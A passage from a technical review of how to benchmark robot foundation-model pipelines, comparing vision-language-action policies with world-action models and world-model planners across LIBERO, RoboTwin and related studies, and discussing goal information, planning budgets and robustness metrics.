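# Benchmarking robot decision systems built on foundation models: how to compare world-model and policy-based pipelines

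## The two kinds of system and why their scores are hard to compare

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as captioned images or internet video, and then adapt to control a robot. Most current models do manipulation, in which one or two robot arms pick up, open, fold or place objects. The model takes in camera images, usually with joint readings and a written instruction, and the system converts its output into motor commands. A benchmark for such systems is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the robot completed each one.

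The models come in two broad kinds. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps images and an instruction directly to actions. The other kind contains a world model, a network that predicts the future scene or a compressed encoding of it, and developers use that prediction in several quite different parts of the system. In both cases, a benchmark score reflects the whole pipeline: the model, the form in which it receives the goal, any search on top of it, the low-level controller and any safety filter.

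### One task, three pipelines

Take an arm at a kitchen counter with a pot in front of it, and the instruction "put the pot on the stove".

A VLA computes a probability distribution over the next few actions, given what the cameras have recorded and the instruction:

$$p(a_{1:H} \mid o, l)$$

Here $o$ is the observation (a single current frame in some systems, a short history in others), $l$ is the instruction and $a_{1:H}$ are the next $H$ actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned to link words like "pot" and "stove" to images. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training from its existing weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case recordings of a person steering the arm through the job. At the counter, the VLA receives the image and the instruction and outputs a movement towards the handle, without having to produce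 a picture of the pot on the stove.

The block of $H$ actions is called an action chunk. In *Cosmos Policy* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot received 25 commands a second in chunks of 50, so each call to the model covered two seconds of movement. The robot finished each chunk before the next call. If the pot slips half a second into a chunk, nothing corrects for it until the chunk ends.

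A world-action model (WAM) starts from a video generator instead. One version predicts the future first and then the actions that lead to it. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, class this as an "imagine-then-execute" design. It amounts to two random draws, one after the other:

$$\hat{v} \sim p(v \mid o, l), \qquad a_{1:H} \sim p(a_{1:H} \mid \hat{v}, o, l)$$

where $\hat{v}$ is one possible run of future video frames. For the pot, the first draw yields a short clip in which the gripper closes on the handle and the pot rises. The second draw comes from an inverse dynamics model, which infers the arm movements that would turn the current frame into that clip. The hope is that choosing an action becomes easier once the desired outcome is on the table. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a long 2026 review of WAMs, lists this as a hypothesis and says that clean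 matched comparisons do not yet exist. Other WAMs generate the video and the actions jointly, refining both out of random noise in the same process, so that neither comes first.

A world-model planner uses prediction the other way round. Its model takes a candidate action sequence as input and predicts the scene that would follow. The planner then runs a loop:

1. Sample a number of action sequences.
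2. Predict the outcome of each one.
3. Score each predicted outcome against the goal, for instance a photograph of the pot on the stove.
4. Execute the first few actions of the best sequence, take a new camera image and start again.

Control engineers call this model predictive control. V-JEPA 2-AC plans towards goal images this way, comparing compressed encodings of scenes rather than pixels. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a recent example.

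WAMs and planners are easily confused because both "imagine" what will happen. The robotics blogger animajumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, distinguishes them by how they choose actions. A WAM generates a video of success and reads the actions off it, while a planner optimises a plan against a model that takes actions as input. The two therefore need different training data. A planner has to predict that a clumsy sweep of the arm will knock the pot to the floor, or it will give that sweep a good score. Sherry Yang of Google and New York University argued in a debate at an RSS robotics conference workshop in July 2026 that world models need plenty of collisions, slips and bad grasps, whereas a policy mostly learns from success and may pick up bad habits from failures (reported by 张, 2026, in *顶会具身辩论赛实况*). Kim and colleagues found that demonstrations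 alone left their model poor at predicting mistakes, so they retrained it on 648 recorded attempts before using it to plan.

### Systems that fit more than one description

*Cosmos Policy* is a WAM that can also run as a planner. The model outputs an action chunk, the future camera images and a value, which estimates how likely the task is to succeed from there. It uses only the actions when run as a direct policy. When run as a planner, it samples several chunks, predicts three futures for each chunk and five values for each future, then executes the chunk with the best combination of its fifteen values. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult real-robot tasks. A leaderboard entry named "Cosmos Policy" could therefore refer to either pipeline.

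Fast-WAM blurs the distinction from the other direction, because it is a WAM that computes the same thing as a VLA when the robot is running. Yuan and colleagues train it to predict video as well as actions, but they block the action part of the network from using the future frames. At run time, the system passes the current frame through the video network once and computes $p(a_{1:H} \mid o, l)$ without generating any future frames. It counts as a WAM because of its video backbone (the pretrained network underneath) and its training objective. To find out whether training on video prediction or generating the future mattered, Yuan and colleagues also built variants that did generate the future. On a simulated two-armed benchmark, these scored 90.6% and 91.3%, compared with 91.8% for Fast-WAM, while a variant trained without video prediction scored 83.8%. On those tasks, at least, the benefit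 seems to come from learning to predict video during training.

Hybrids combine parts of both designs. In π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, a world model generates an image of the next subgoal, such as the pot in the air above the burner, and a VLA-style action module moves the arm towards it. Motus joins a video generator to a separate vision-language model. Yuan and colleagues classify Motus as a WAM, but Zhang and colleagues call it a hybrid because its actions depend on the separate vision-language model. Anyone who compares the average WAM score with the average VLA score is therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, whether to count Motus as a WAM.

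The term "world model" can even include VLAs. In an interview with 邱 (2026), *专访智源研究院院长王仲远*, Wang Zhongyuan, who directs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sorts world models into four families, centred on language, pixels, 3D structure and compressed visual representations. VLAs belong to the language family.

This looseness also affects the main dispute of 2026, which is whether world models will replace VLAs. Jim Fan, who heads NVIDIA's GEAR lab, argues that they will. KOCPC's *The Endgame in Robotics Research* (2026) reported his April talk as announcing the end of the VLA era, and DoNews' *世界模型* (2026) describes his meme of a WAM standing at a VLA's gravestone. Guo Yandong, founder of the Chinese robotics company 智平方 (Zhipingfang), replies in 智东西's *智平方郭彦东：世界模型并非VLA的竞争路线，而是核心组成部分* (2026) that a world model is a core component of a VLA, but he defines "VLA" so broadly that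 Fan's WAMs would qualify.

### From an episode to a success rate

Almost all scores in this field come from closed-loop tests, in which the robot's actions change the scene and the system must continue from the new state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the cup still on the table, and the system either recovers or fails. A cheaper offline test never reaches that situation, because it compares a model's outputs with recorded human actions.

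The usual measure is the success rate. For $N$ episodes,

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\text{success}_i]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the episode met the task's success condition and 0 otherwise. A robot that puts the pot on the stove in 45 of 50 episodes scores 90%. One that lifts the pot perfectly every time and drops it an inch short scores 0%. That is not a far-fetched case. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, asked a real robot to put three blocks in a bowl; their version of Fast-WAM placed at least one block in 80% of trials and all three in none, for a success rate of zero. Kim and colleagues gave partial credit on their real-robot tasks, so their percentages there measure something else.

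Much of the comparison between VLAs and WAMs relies on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO, introduced in 2023 as a benchmark for lifelong learning, uses a simulated Franka Panda arm and has four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object varies the objects, LIBERO-Goal varies the instruction, and LIBERO-Long has tasks with several steps. Developers get 50 training demonstrations per task, and a typical evaluation runs 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in all.

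RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for two arms, such as handing over a block or hanging up a mug. In the set-up that Yuan and colleagues followed, one model learns all 50 tasks from 2,500 demonstrations in tidy scenes and 25,000 in heavily randomised ones, and is then tested 100 times per task in each type of scene. Averaging over the 50 tasks hides large differences on individual tasks. In tidy scenes, Fast-WAM averaged 91.9% and its jointly predicting variant 90.8%, but on opening a microwave they scored 62% and 3%.

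### Clean LIBERO scores have run out of room

LIBERO scores used to differ widely between systems. Yuan and colleagues quote 76.5% for OpenVLA, a well-known VLA from 2024, and Kim and colleagues quote 72.4% for Diffusion Policy, a smaller policy without a pretrained backbone. By September 2026, the scores differed little. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran each of six released systems through the standard, unperturbed LIBERO tasks three times, for a total of 6,000 episodes per system.

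| System | Kind | Average of the four suites (%) | LIBERO-Long only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 96.52 | 91.40 |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 96.55 | 93.53 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 97.63 | 96.60 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | VLA | 97.88 | 95.30 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | VLA | 97.92 | 95.27 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | 98.10 | 95.80 |

The best and worst systems differ by 1.58 points, or about 32 episodes in 2,000. Several systems next to each other in the table differ by less than repeated runs of a single system do, and Wang and colleagues decline to rank them. They consider only the runs of π0.5, Fast-WAM and GR00T-N1.7 close enough to the official procedure for strict comparison. Scores are still somewhat spread out on LIBERO-Long, where Cosmos Policy moves from fourth place to first.

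The developers of two of these systems reported higher scores. Yuan and colleagues reported 97.6% for Fast-WAM, and Kim and colleagues reported 98.5% for Cosmos Policy. Wang and colleagues measured both at roughly a point lower, a difference of more than half the gap between the best and worst of the six systems. They list some things that can change a score even on the same benchmark: a different checkpoint (saved set of weights), prompt, software wrapper, number of trials, rule for ending an episode, or way of averaging.

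Two methods that nearly tie on LIBERO may also perform very differently elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with a WAM that generates the future first, using the same video backbone for both. When trained and tested on LIBERO, Fast-WAM scored 97.6% and the other system 98.5%. Kapoor and colleagues then trained new copies on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations, and tested them on three simulated tasks absent from the training data. Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the other system in 96.7%. Wang and colleagues likewise found much wider gaps among their six systems on perturbed versions of LIBERO.

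### What else differs between two published scores

If one paper reports 90% for a VLA and another reports 80% for a planner, the two systems may have been given different goals. The instruction "Put the pot on the stove" doesn't specify the burner or the position of the handle. A goal photograph shows both, but someone has to supply the photograph.

The two systems will almost certainly have learned from different data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the WAM LingBot-VA trained on 16,000 hours of recordings from various robots before it was trained on its target tasks, while Cosmos Policy had no such robot pretraining. This pretraining can matter a lot. In the tidy RoboTwin scenes, Yuan and colleagues list LingBot-VA at 92.9% with it and 80.6% without it.

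Scores also depend on the simulator. In tables compiled by the same researchers, π0.5 scores 96.9% on LIBERO and 79.8% on RoboTwin. Moving from simulation to a real robot can even reverse a ranking. Fast-WAM beat π0.5 by 12 points on RoboTwin, but when Yuan and colleagues tested both on folding towels with a real Galaxea R1 Lite robot, the pretrained π0.5 succeeded more often and finished sooner.

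Finally, the systems may have used very different amounts of computation for each decision. When Kim and colleagues ran Cosmos Policy as a planner, it used a separate GPU for each candidate action sequence and still needed about five seconds to choose two seconds of movement.

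## Giving planners and policies the same task

A benchmark may report two success rates for "put the pot on the stove", one for a VLA and one for a world-model planner. The VLA received that sentence, but the planner more likely received a photograph of the finished scene. The photograph fixes details that the sentence leaves open, without showing which of them matter. If someone moved a spoon before taking the photograph, moving the spoon to match it also raises the planner's score.

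Experimenters often supply more than this. They may give the planner a series of images from an expert's solution, so that it only has to reach the next one. They may pass the planner's predictions to a vision-language model, which picks the outcome that best fits the instruction. This adds a second large pretrained model to the pipeline, along with whatever it learned about mugs and baskets in pretraining. In a simulator, they can also give only one of the systems the exact position of every object.

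A small change in the goal can change the score a lot. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested one planner on sixteen simulated tasks, giving it a picture of the finished task as the goal. The planner succeeded 52% of the time when the picture came from an expert's solution of the same episode, but 32% of the time when it came from another episode of the same task, where the objects could be in different places. The model, the search and the tasks were the same in both runs.

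### Goal information and planning budget

The other quantity to pin down is the planning budget. A planner that samples and refines candidate action sequences uses

$$B = N \times K \times I$$

predicted steps for each decision, where $N$ is the number of candidates, $K$ the number of steps it predicts for each and $I$ the number of rounds of refinement. Multiplying by the number of times it replans gives the budget for an episode. The standard planner in the Alrasheed study used 100 candidates, five steps and three rounds, which makes 1,500 predicted steps per decision, and it made up to 100 decisions per episode. A plain VLA uses no predicted steps at all, though each call to it may be expensive. The count also ignores the size of the world model, so it is a good way to compare two searches over one model and a poor way to compare two models. For that, one needs seconds or arithmetic operations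 on stated hardware.

A fair protocol can give every system the same goal information and the same amount of computation. This is often impossible, because many VLAs don't accept a goal photograph as input and many planners don't accept text. The alternative is to run a system with several levels of goal information and several compute budgets, and report the success rate at each. Readers can then at least see how many percentage points a goal image or a sixfold increase in computation adds.

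The best-known early comparison gave every system its goal as photographs but did not equalize their computing budgets. In 2025, Assran and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA 2-AC on real Franka arms in two labs against Octo, an open robot policy, and in one of the labs against a planner built on NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo. The Cosmos planner never completed either task. But V-JEPA 2-AC scored 800 candidates per round and took 16 seconds per action, while the Cosmos planner scored 80 and took four minutes. The result shows that planning in compressed representations was much faster, but it is weaker evidence of how well a Cosmos planner would perform with ten times the candidates. The pick-and-place tasks also came with two intermediate photographs,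 one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. Octo is no longer a strong baseline, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

### How far ahead a planner can aim

Those intermediate photographs matter a great deal. Alrasheed and colleagues (September 2026) measured how close a target must be for a planner to aim at it. They built each planner by pairing one of five fixed-weight visual encoders with a small predictor that takes actions and predicts the next encoded scene. Most tests used the encoder V-JEPA 2.1 and Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which one arm opens doors, presses buttons and pushes objects.

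The rollout horizon $K$ is the number of control steps that the model predicts for each candidate. The target lookahead $L$ is how many steps ahead the target image lies in an expert's demonstration. With $K=5$ and $L=20$, the planner compares its prediction for five steps ahead with a target image from twenty steps ahead.

The planner scores a candidate action sequence $\mathbf{a}$ by the closest it comes to the target:

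$$d(\mathbf{a}) = 1 - \max_{k \le K}\, \cos\left(\hat{z}_k(\mathbf{a}),\, z_L\right)$$

Here $\hat{z}_k(\mathbf{a})$ is the predicted encoding after $k$ steps and $z_L$ is the encoding of the target image. Lower scores are better, and the score is zero when the two encodings point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1.

To test whether this score can be used to pick good actions, the researchers stopped an expert demonstration partway through and scored the expert's next five steps alongside 100 random action sequences. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that scored better than the expert's, where 0 is perfect and 50 is chance. The plannable range is the largest tested lookahead at which the average expert percentile is 10 or lower.

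With five-step rollouts, the plannable range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and between five and ten across the five encoders. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. For most of the episode, therefore, a planner that aims straight at the final image can't use its score to choose reliably between actions.

A predictor 81 times larger predicted better but had the same range, which suggests that the limit isn't simply due to a weak model. Training the predictor on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five steps to ten, but training on longer rollouts didn't extend it further. Predicting further ahead at decision time did help. For a target twenty steps away, the expert percentile was 33 with a five-step rollout, 16 with a ten-step rollout and 0 with a twenty-step rollout, meaning that the expert beat all 100 random sequences every time.

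This happens because candidates that all stop after five steps, when the target is twenty steps away, end up at about the same distance from it. Good actions can even score badly, because a gripper may have to move away from its final position before it can grasp anything. On the drawer-closing task, with the target twenty steps ahead, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert.

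Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty, so prediction error can't explain the drop. The learned model succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps. The two planners used slightly different scores, since the simulator version measured the true distances of the hand and objects to their targets. Both also followed targets from an expert's solution, so even the 92% was achieved with expert help.

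The plannable range depends on how it is measured. The five encoders have ranges of zero to five steps with a threshold of 5 instead of 10, and five to twenty steps with a threshold of 20. Random sequences are also easy to beat. When the researchers replaced them with slightly altered versions of the expert's actions and matched the rollout to the target, the encoder DINOv2 dropped from first place to fourth. Still, on seven of eight further tasks, the range correctly predicted whether the planner would almost always succeed or usually fail.

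A test on recorded data, in which no robot moved, suggests that real robots may be no easier. On 2,958 episodes from BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot demonstrations, the learned predictors had ranges of zero to five recorded steps. The released V-JEPA 2-AC, which had trained on different data, ranked the recorded actions well for a target one step ahead but close to chance for a target ten steps ahead.

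### What expert subgoals are worth

The closed-loop results below show how each kind of help affects performance. Each row uses V-JEPA 2.1 on the same sixteen tasks and covers 320 episodes.

| Target | Steps predicted per candidate | New camera image after each step | Predicted steps per decision | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the finished task | 5 | No | 1,500 | 23 |
| Image of the finished task | 5 | Yes | 1,500 | 30 |
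| Image of the finished task | 30 | No | 9,000 | 36 |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | Yes | 1,530 | 47 |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | Yes | 9,000 | 52 |
| Expert subgoals five steps ahead | 5 | Yes | 1,500 | 76 |

In the rows without new images, the planner sees the scene once and then plans from its own predictions, so small errors can accumulate over a whole episode. Taking a new image after every step adds only 7 points when the rollout is short. Predicting all the way to the goal adds another 17 points with practically the same amount of computation, even though the planner can then evaluate only 17 candidates instead of 100. Using six times as much computation adds 5 more points.

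Expert subgoals raise the planner's score from 30% to 76% with the same model, search and budget. At each step, the planner finds the moment in an expert's demonstration most like the current scene, then aims for the image five steps later. The demonstration starts from exactly the same arrangement of objects as the test episode, so the planner has a solution to that episode to follow.

A planner given subgoals still has to work out the movements. In an earlier run of the experiment, on four tasks with three encoders, the planner scored 76% with subgoals, and 0.8% when its predictor was untrained. But if a planner scores 30% alone and 76% with subgoals, both scores should be reported.

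Alrasheed and colleagues also fine-tuned the VLA π0 on the thirteen training tasks, where it scored 79%, against 82% for the planner with subgoals. On four close variants of those tasks, such as closing a tap instead of opening it, the VLA scored 25% and the planner 99%. This gap could mislead, because the planner had an expert's solution to each variant and the VLA did not. The VLA had a different advantage, as its input included the object's exact position from the simulator. The researchers do not rank the two systems. On four tasks with unfamiliar objects or movements, the VLA scored 2.5% and the planner 10%.

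A useful next test would replace the expert with a model that generates the subgoal images, as π0.7 does. The score would then include the subgoal generator's mistakes, which would also affect a robot outside the laboratory.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

A planner can also choose among actions proposed by a VLA instead of searching for its own. In the same study, π0 proposed eight action chunks at each control step, the world model predicted five steps of each, and the robot executed the start of the chunk predicted to come closest to the next expert subgoal. Success on the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. Assembly, dial-turning, reaching and pick-and-place account for 35 of the 39 extra successes, since the VLA was already at or near 100% on nine others. Selection can only choose among the actions the VLA proposes, and it added two successes in 60 episodes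 on the three tasks held out of training.

The combined system scored 77%, but it uses more computation at each control step than the VLA alone. It draws eight chunks and predicts 40 steps in total, while the VLA draws two chunks and predicts nothing. The two systems also differed in that the VLA baseline took its two actions from separate draws, while the combined system took both from the same chunk. The researchers ruled this out as the explanation for the gap by testing a VLA that also took both actions from one chunk, which scored 64%.

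The study also ran the selection with an untrained predictor on the seven tasks where the VLA had room to improve. This used as much computation as the trained predictor and did worse than the VLA alone, so the extra computation did not help without learned dynamics. An untrained predictor is a very weak baseline, though. Someone building a robot would want to know whether the same computation and subgoals would help more if used differently. The VLA could be trained to take the subgoal image as an input, so that both systems have the same information. It could also draw eight chunks and let a small network, using about as much computation as the predictor, pick one without predicting the future. A third option is to use the extra computation to run a larger VLA. The study includes none of these comparisons, so the 12-point gain measures the combined value of a world model, expert subgoals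 and about four times as many draws from the policy.

### World Action Planner against end-to-end policies

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, compare a planner with current policies directly and report very large differences. Their system works from an instruction and does without expert subgoals. It relies on a vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to supply the ideas and judge the results:

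1. The vision-language model proposes a movement by marking a target position in several camera views, and the system works out the position in 3D.
2. A video world model predicts what would happen. Its input includes drawings of the robot's future joint positions, which generalised better to new movements than a list of numbers did.
3. The vision-language model watches the prediction and corrects large mistakes, for instance by raising the gripper so that a can clears the rim of a basket.
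4. The system tries a handful of nearby positions or angles in the world model, and the vision-language model picks the best.
5. The robot executes it. In some tests, a small policy trained on demonstrations then takes over for the grasp, and the world model has already predicted what that policy will do from each candidate position.

They tested it in four settings. The first combined two familiar tasks into a longer task, such as putting two mugs on two plates. The second moved the objects in LIBERO scenes to unfamiliar places. The other two used tasks with no expert demonstrations, one in simulation and one on a real Franka arm.

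| Success (%) | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | DREAMSTEER | Vision-language planner, no world model | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined tasks | 9.6 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| New layout | 1.7 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 37.7 | 82.0 |
| New task | 10.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 78.0 |
| New task, real robot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 65.0 |

DREAMSTEER uses a world model to choose mainly among π0.5's proposals. It does a little better than π0.5 but has the limitation described above, because most of the candidates reach for the wrong place when π0.5 does.

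The most informative column is for the vision-language planner, which uses the same Gemini model, grasping policy and controller as World Action Planner but executes its proposals without first predicting the outcome. On the joined tasks, it beats π0.5 by 32 points, and the world model and search add another 30. On the new layouts, the corresponding gains are 36 and 44 points. Comparing World Action Planner with π0.5 alone would therefore make the contribution of the world model and search look about twice as large as it is. On the real robot, however, nearly all of the gain came from prediction. The vision-language planner kept driving the can into the basket's rim, a collision clearly visible in the predicted video.

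The policies performed well on the individual tasks that make up the joined ones, with π0.5 averaging 95.8% and Cosmos Policy 93% across the full training suite. Zhang, Huang and Du had the vision-language model split the long instruction and give the policies one familiar instruction at a time. The policies typically finished the first half and then stopped, because no demonstration showed the arm moving from the end of one task to the start of the next. The exception was putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer, where π0.5 scored 44%. That job needs hardly any movement between the two tasks.

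World Action Planner also needed fewer demonstrations. For the joined tasks, its grasping policy learned from 30 demonstrations of each individual task, while π0.5 and Cosmos Policy learned from 40 to 50. For the new layouts, its grasping policy learned from five per task, while the other two again learned from 40 to 50. Its world model learned from the same demonstrations plus copies with random noise in the actions, 70 for each individual task for the joined tasks and ten per task for the new layouts.

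Giving every system the same data is less clearly fair on the new tasks. In the real-robot test, all the systems could learn from the same ten recordings of failed attempts. A world model can learn about collisions from failures, but they give a policy nothing worth imitating, so π0.5 and Cosmos Policy were almost certain to score zero. The ability to learn from failures is an advantage of planning. But a company would give π0.5 some successful demonstrations, so the most useful comparison for the company would be how many π0.5 needs to reach 65%.

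The planner is slow. Predicting 20 frames takes about 17 seconds on an A100 GPU, correcting a proposal takes around 30 seconds, and the local search takes two to three minutes. These delays matter much more when the scene can move by itself. To reduce them, the system plans only at the start of each subtask. A complete real-robot task with correction alone took about two minutes.

World Action Planner uses its predictions efficiently. With six candidates, it scored 72% on the joined tasks and 82% on the new layouts. VLMPC, an earlier planner that samples candidates at random around a proposal, scored 46% and 50% with 16, even though it used the real simulator for its predictions and both planners made the same number of calls to the vision-language model. This is partly because World Action Planner searches over two or three numbers, the gripper's target position and sometimes its angle,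 instead of over whole action sequences. Halving the spacing of a grid takes four times as many candidates in two dimensions and eight times as many in three, so a grid search over a 40-step action chunk would be impractical.

### When planning should beat imitation

Zhang, Huang and Du also give a theoretical argument for why planning should generalise better. They consider $|\mathcal{C}|$ tasks that share states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$ and physics but have different goals. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, and each learner gets $n$ training episodes to divide among the tasks in advance. The imitator learns from an expert's actions, while the planner explores without an expert to learn the physics and then plans for whichever goal it is given.

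Their theorem, stated informally, compares how much reward each learner loses relative to the best possible behaviour. The planner's loss on every task shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, one can construct a collection of tasks on which its average loss is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{H,\ \frac{H\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{C}|}{n}\right\}$$

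When a pot slides across a counter in an episode, the planner learns something about pots that is useful for every goal. The imitator learns from an expert's action only what to do for one goal, so with 100 tasks it has about a hundredth of the data for each.

Planning's advantage in the theorem comes from the number of tasks. More data favours policies, because their loss bound falls as $1/n$ while planning's falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a target loss of $\epsilon$, the theorem favours planning only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly $H^4|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon$. In a toy world with ten steps, 100 states, four actions and a target loss of 0.1, that threshold is about 40 million tasks, leaving out constants. These are worst-case bounds, so planning may well win with far fewer tasks in practice, as it did with five joined tasks, but the theorem doesn't explain that result.

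The theorem assumes a finite set of states and a planner that can find the best plan in the world it has learned. Most importantly, it assumes that the planner can tell whether an outcome is good for a goal it has never trained on. In World Action Planner, the vision-language model makes that judgment. If the planner had to learn what counts as success separately for each task, it would face the same penalty as the imitator. Any comparison therefore depends heavily on the judge, because removing it from the planner or giving it to the policy changes the theoretical argument.

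### One interface for many world models

Another approach changes only the world model and keeps the rest of the pipeline fixed. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a common interface. In the usual planning loop, a base policy proposes candidate action plans, and the interface translates each one into a text description, a camera path or a list of low-level actions, depending on which input the world model expects. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that such a closed-loop test is harder than predicting a recorded video, because errors accumulate when the robot keeps acting on its own predictions.

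The platform has four kinds of task, and the benefit of a world model varied widely among them. In active recognition, the robot moves around to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from a bad angle. A vision-language model succeeded in 50.3% of episodes alone and in up to 64.8% with a world model. In navigation to the place shown in a photograph, success rose from 35.4% to as much as 46.5%. In robot manipulation, it rose from 44.5% to 46.5%, or about four more successes in 200 episodes, and world models that had not trained on robot data gave no improvement. Predicting how a view changes as the camera moves is evidently easier than predicting how a gripper affects the objects it handles.

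Even with the common interface, the base policies in the manipulation test received different inputs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave the vision-language model the exact positions of the objects because it couldn't control the arm precisely from images. They also tested a 3D diffusion policy without those positions, which scored 24.0% alone and 44.7% with the same world model. The world model therefore added 2 points to the vision-language model's score and 21 to the diffusion policy's, though the two policies differ in more than their access to object positions.

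Their best-known finding is that good-looking video doesn't guarantee success. They rated each model's images with two networks trained to match human taste, then plotted the ratings against success in active recognition. Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, produces attractive clips but is controlled by text prompts, and it scored 58.3%. SVD, a model about a tenth of the size, scored 61.0% after further training on actions and their results. The same training raised Wan2.1's score to 62.6%. Models whose predictions matched the intended movements more closely tended to score higher. Runway Gen4, a commercial generator, is a large exception, since it scored 64.8% with text prompts and no such training. Control over the predicted movement is therefore a better guide to success than image quality, which is unreliable, but much of the difference in scores remains unexplained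 by either.

The planning budget mattered about as much as the choice of model. When SVD made an average of 11 predictions per episode instead of three, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. This 7.6-point gain is larger than the difference between most pairs of world models on the same task, so comparing two models at different budgets could easily rank them in the wrong order.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

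*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available tests into eight levels by how directly each bears on a robot's decisions.

| Level | Question about the world model | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the video look real? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
| L1 | Does it match what happened in a recording? | Pixel or feature error |
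| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| L3 | Does it obey physics and geometry? | Physics questions, depth and contact checks |
| L4 | Does a different action produce the right change? | Action-effect tests |
| L5 | Does it predict success, reward or a violated constraint? | Accuracy and calibration |
| L6 | Does it rank policies as a real test would? | Correlation, pairwise ranking |
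| L7 | Do decisions improve when a system uses it? | Planning success, gain over a base policy |

At L4, a model starts to be useful for planning, as opposed to producing plausible video. A model can do well on the first four levels by predicting what usually happens next, regardless of the action. Yu and colleagues warn that the levels don't form a single scale because they mix several distinctions, such as those between recorded and chosen actions and between fixed and optimised policies. V-JEPA 2 is useful for planning but generates no video to rate at L0.

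A success rate at L7 depends on the search, the score, the goal and the rest of the pipeline as well as on the world model, so L7 isn't automatically the best test either. In the plannable-range study, a larger predictor predicted better but ranked actions no better, because the problem was in the distance between the rollout and the target. Someone with only the final success rate could easily have blamed the model. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend pairing L7 results with tests at L4 to L6. In the roughly forty studies they reviewed that could support claims about decisions, the most common evidence was at L1 and L7, with little in between.

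Hardly any of those studies measured what happens when a planner exploits its model's mistakes. A planner picks the candidate with the best predicted outcome, and sometimes that candidate looks best only because the model is wrong about it. Considering more candidates gives the planner more chances to find such an error. Yu and colleagues propose reporting an exploitability gap, the difference between the predicted and real value of the actions the search selects. When Alrasheed and colleagues let their world model choose among 1, 8, 16 and 32 proposals from π0, success peaked at 16. Perhaps the policy's additional proposals were too similar to the earlier ones, or perhaps the search had begun to exploit flaws in the model. Comparing predicted and real outcomes for the chosen actions could help distinguish these explanations, which can't be done from success rates alone.

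## Robustness to unfamiliar scenes and instructions

A robot that puts the pot on the stove in 98% of episodes may fail if someone bumps the camera or says "cooker" instead of "stove". Standard LIBERO scores don't measure this, because the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes and the instructions are identical to those used in training. To find such failures, researchers build perturbation benchmarks, which keep the task and its success condition, change one factor before the episode begins, and run the same checkpoint again.

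A change of this kind is a static shift, because it stays fixed for the whole episode. The next section covers faults that appear while the arm is moving. Papers often call the changed conditions out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike a system's training data. Whether a condition is OOD depends on the system as well as the test, since a yellow lamp is not OOD for a robot that trained under coloured lights.

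### Success, drop and retention

A perturbation test gives two success rates, one clean and one perturbed. There are two common ways to compare them:

$$\text{drop} = \text{SR}_{\text{clean}} - \text{SR}_{\text{pert}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{\text{SR}_{\text{pert}}}{\text{SR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Absolute and relative drops in success can disagree about which system is more robust. Suppose system A puts the pot on the stove in 90 of 100 episodes with the original camera position and in 63 of 100 after someone moves the camera, while system B falls from 50 to 30. B loses fewer percentage points (20 versus 27), but A keeps a larger share of its successes (70% versus 60%). If all that matters is getting the pot on the stove, A is the better choice because it succeeds about twice as often with the moved camera.

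The drop in success rate can make weak systems look robust, because a robot that never succeeds in clean conditions cannot get worse. Retention is unreliable when clean success is low, because a few lucky episodes can change the ratio a lot. Neither measure is very informative without the perturbed success rate.

### Two benchmarks with the same seven factors

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-Plus* by generating 14,000 altered versions of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, spread evenly over seven factors. They ran several existing models on these versions, removed the ones that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest. The finished benchmark has 10,030 test cases.

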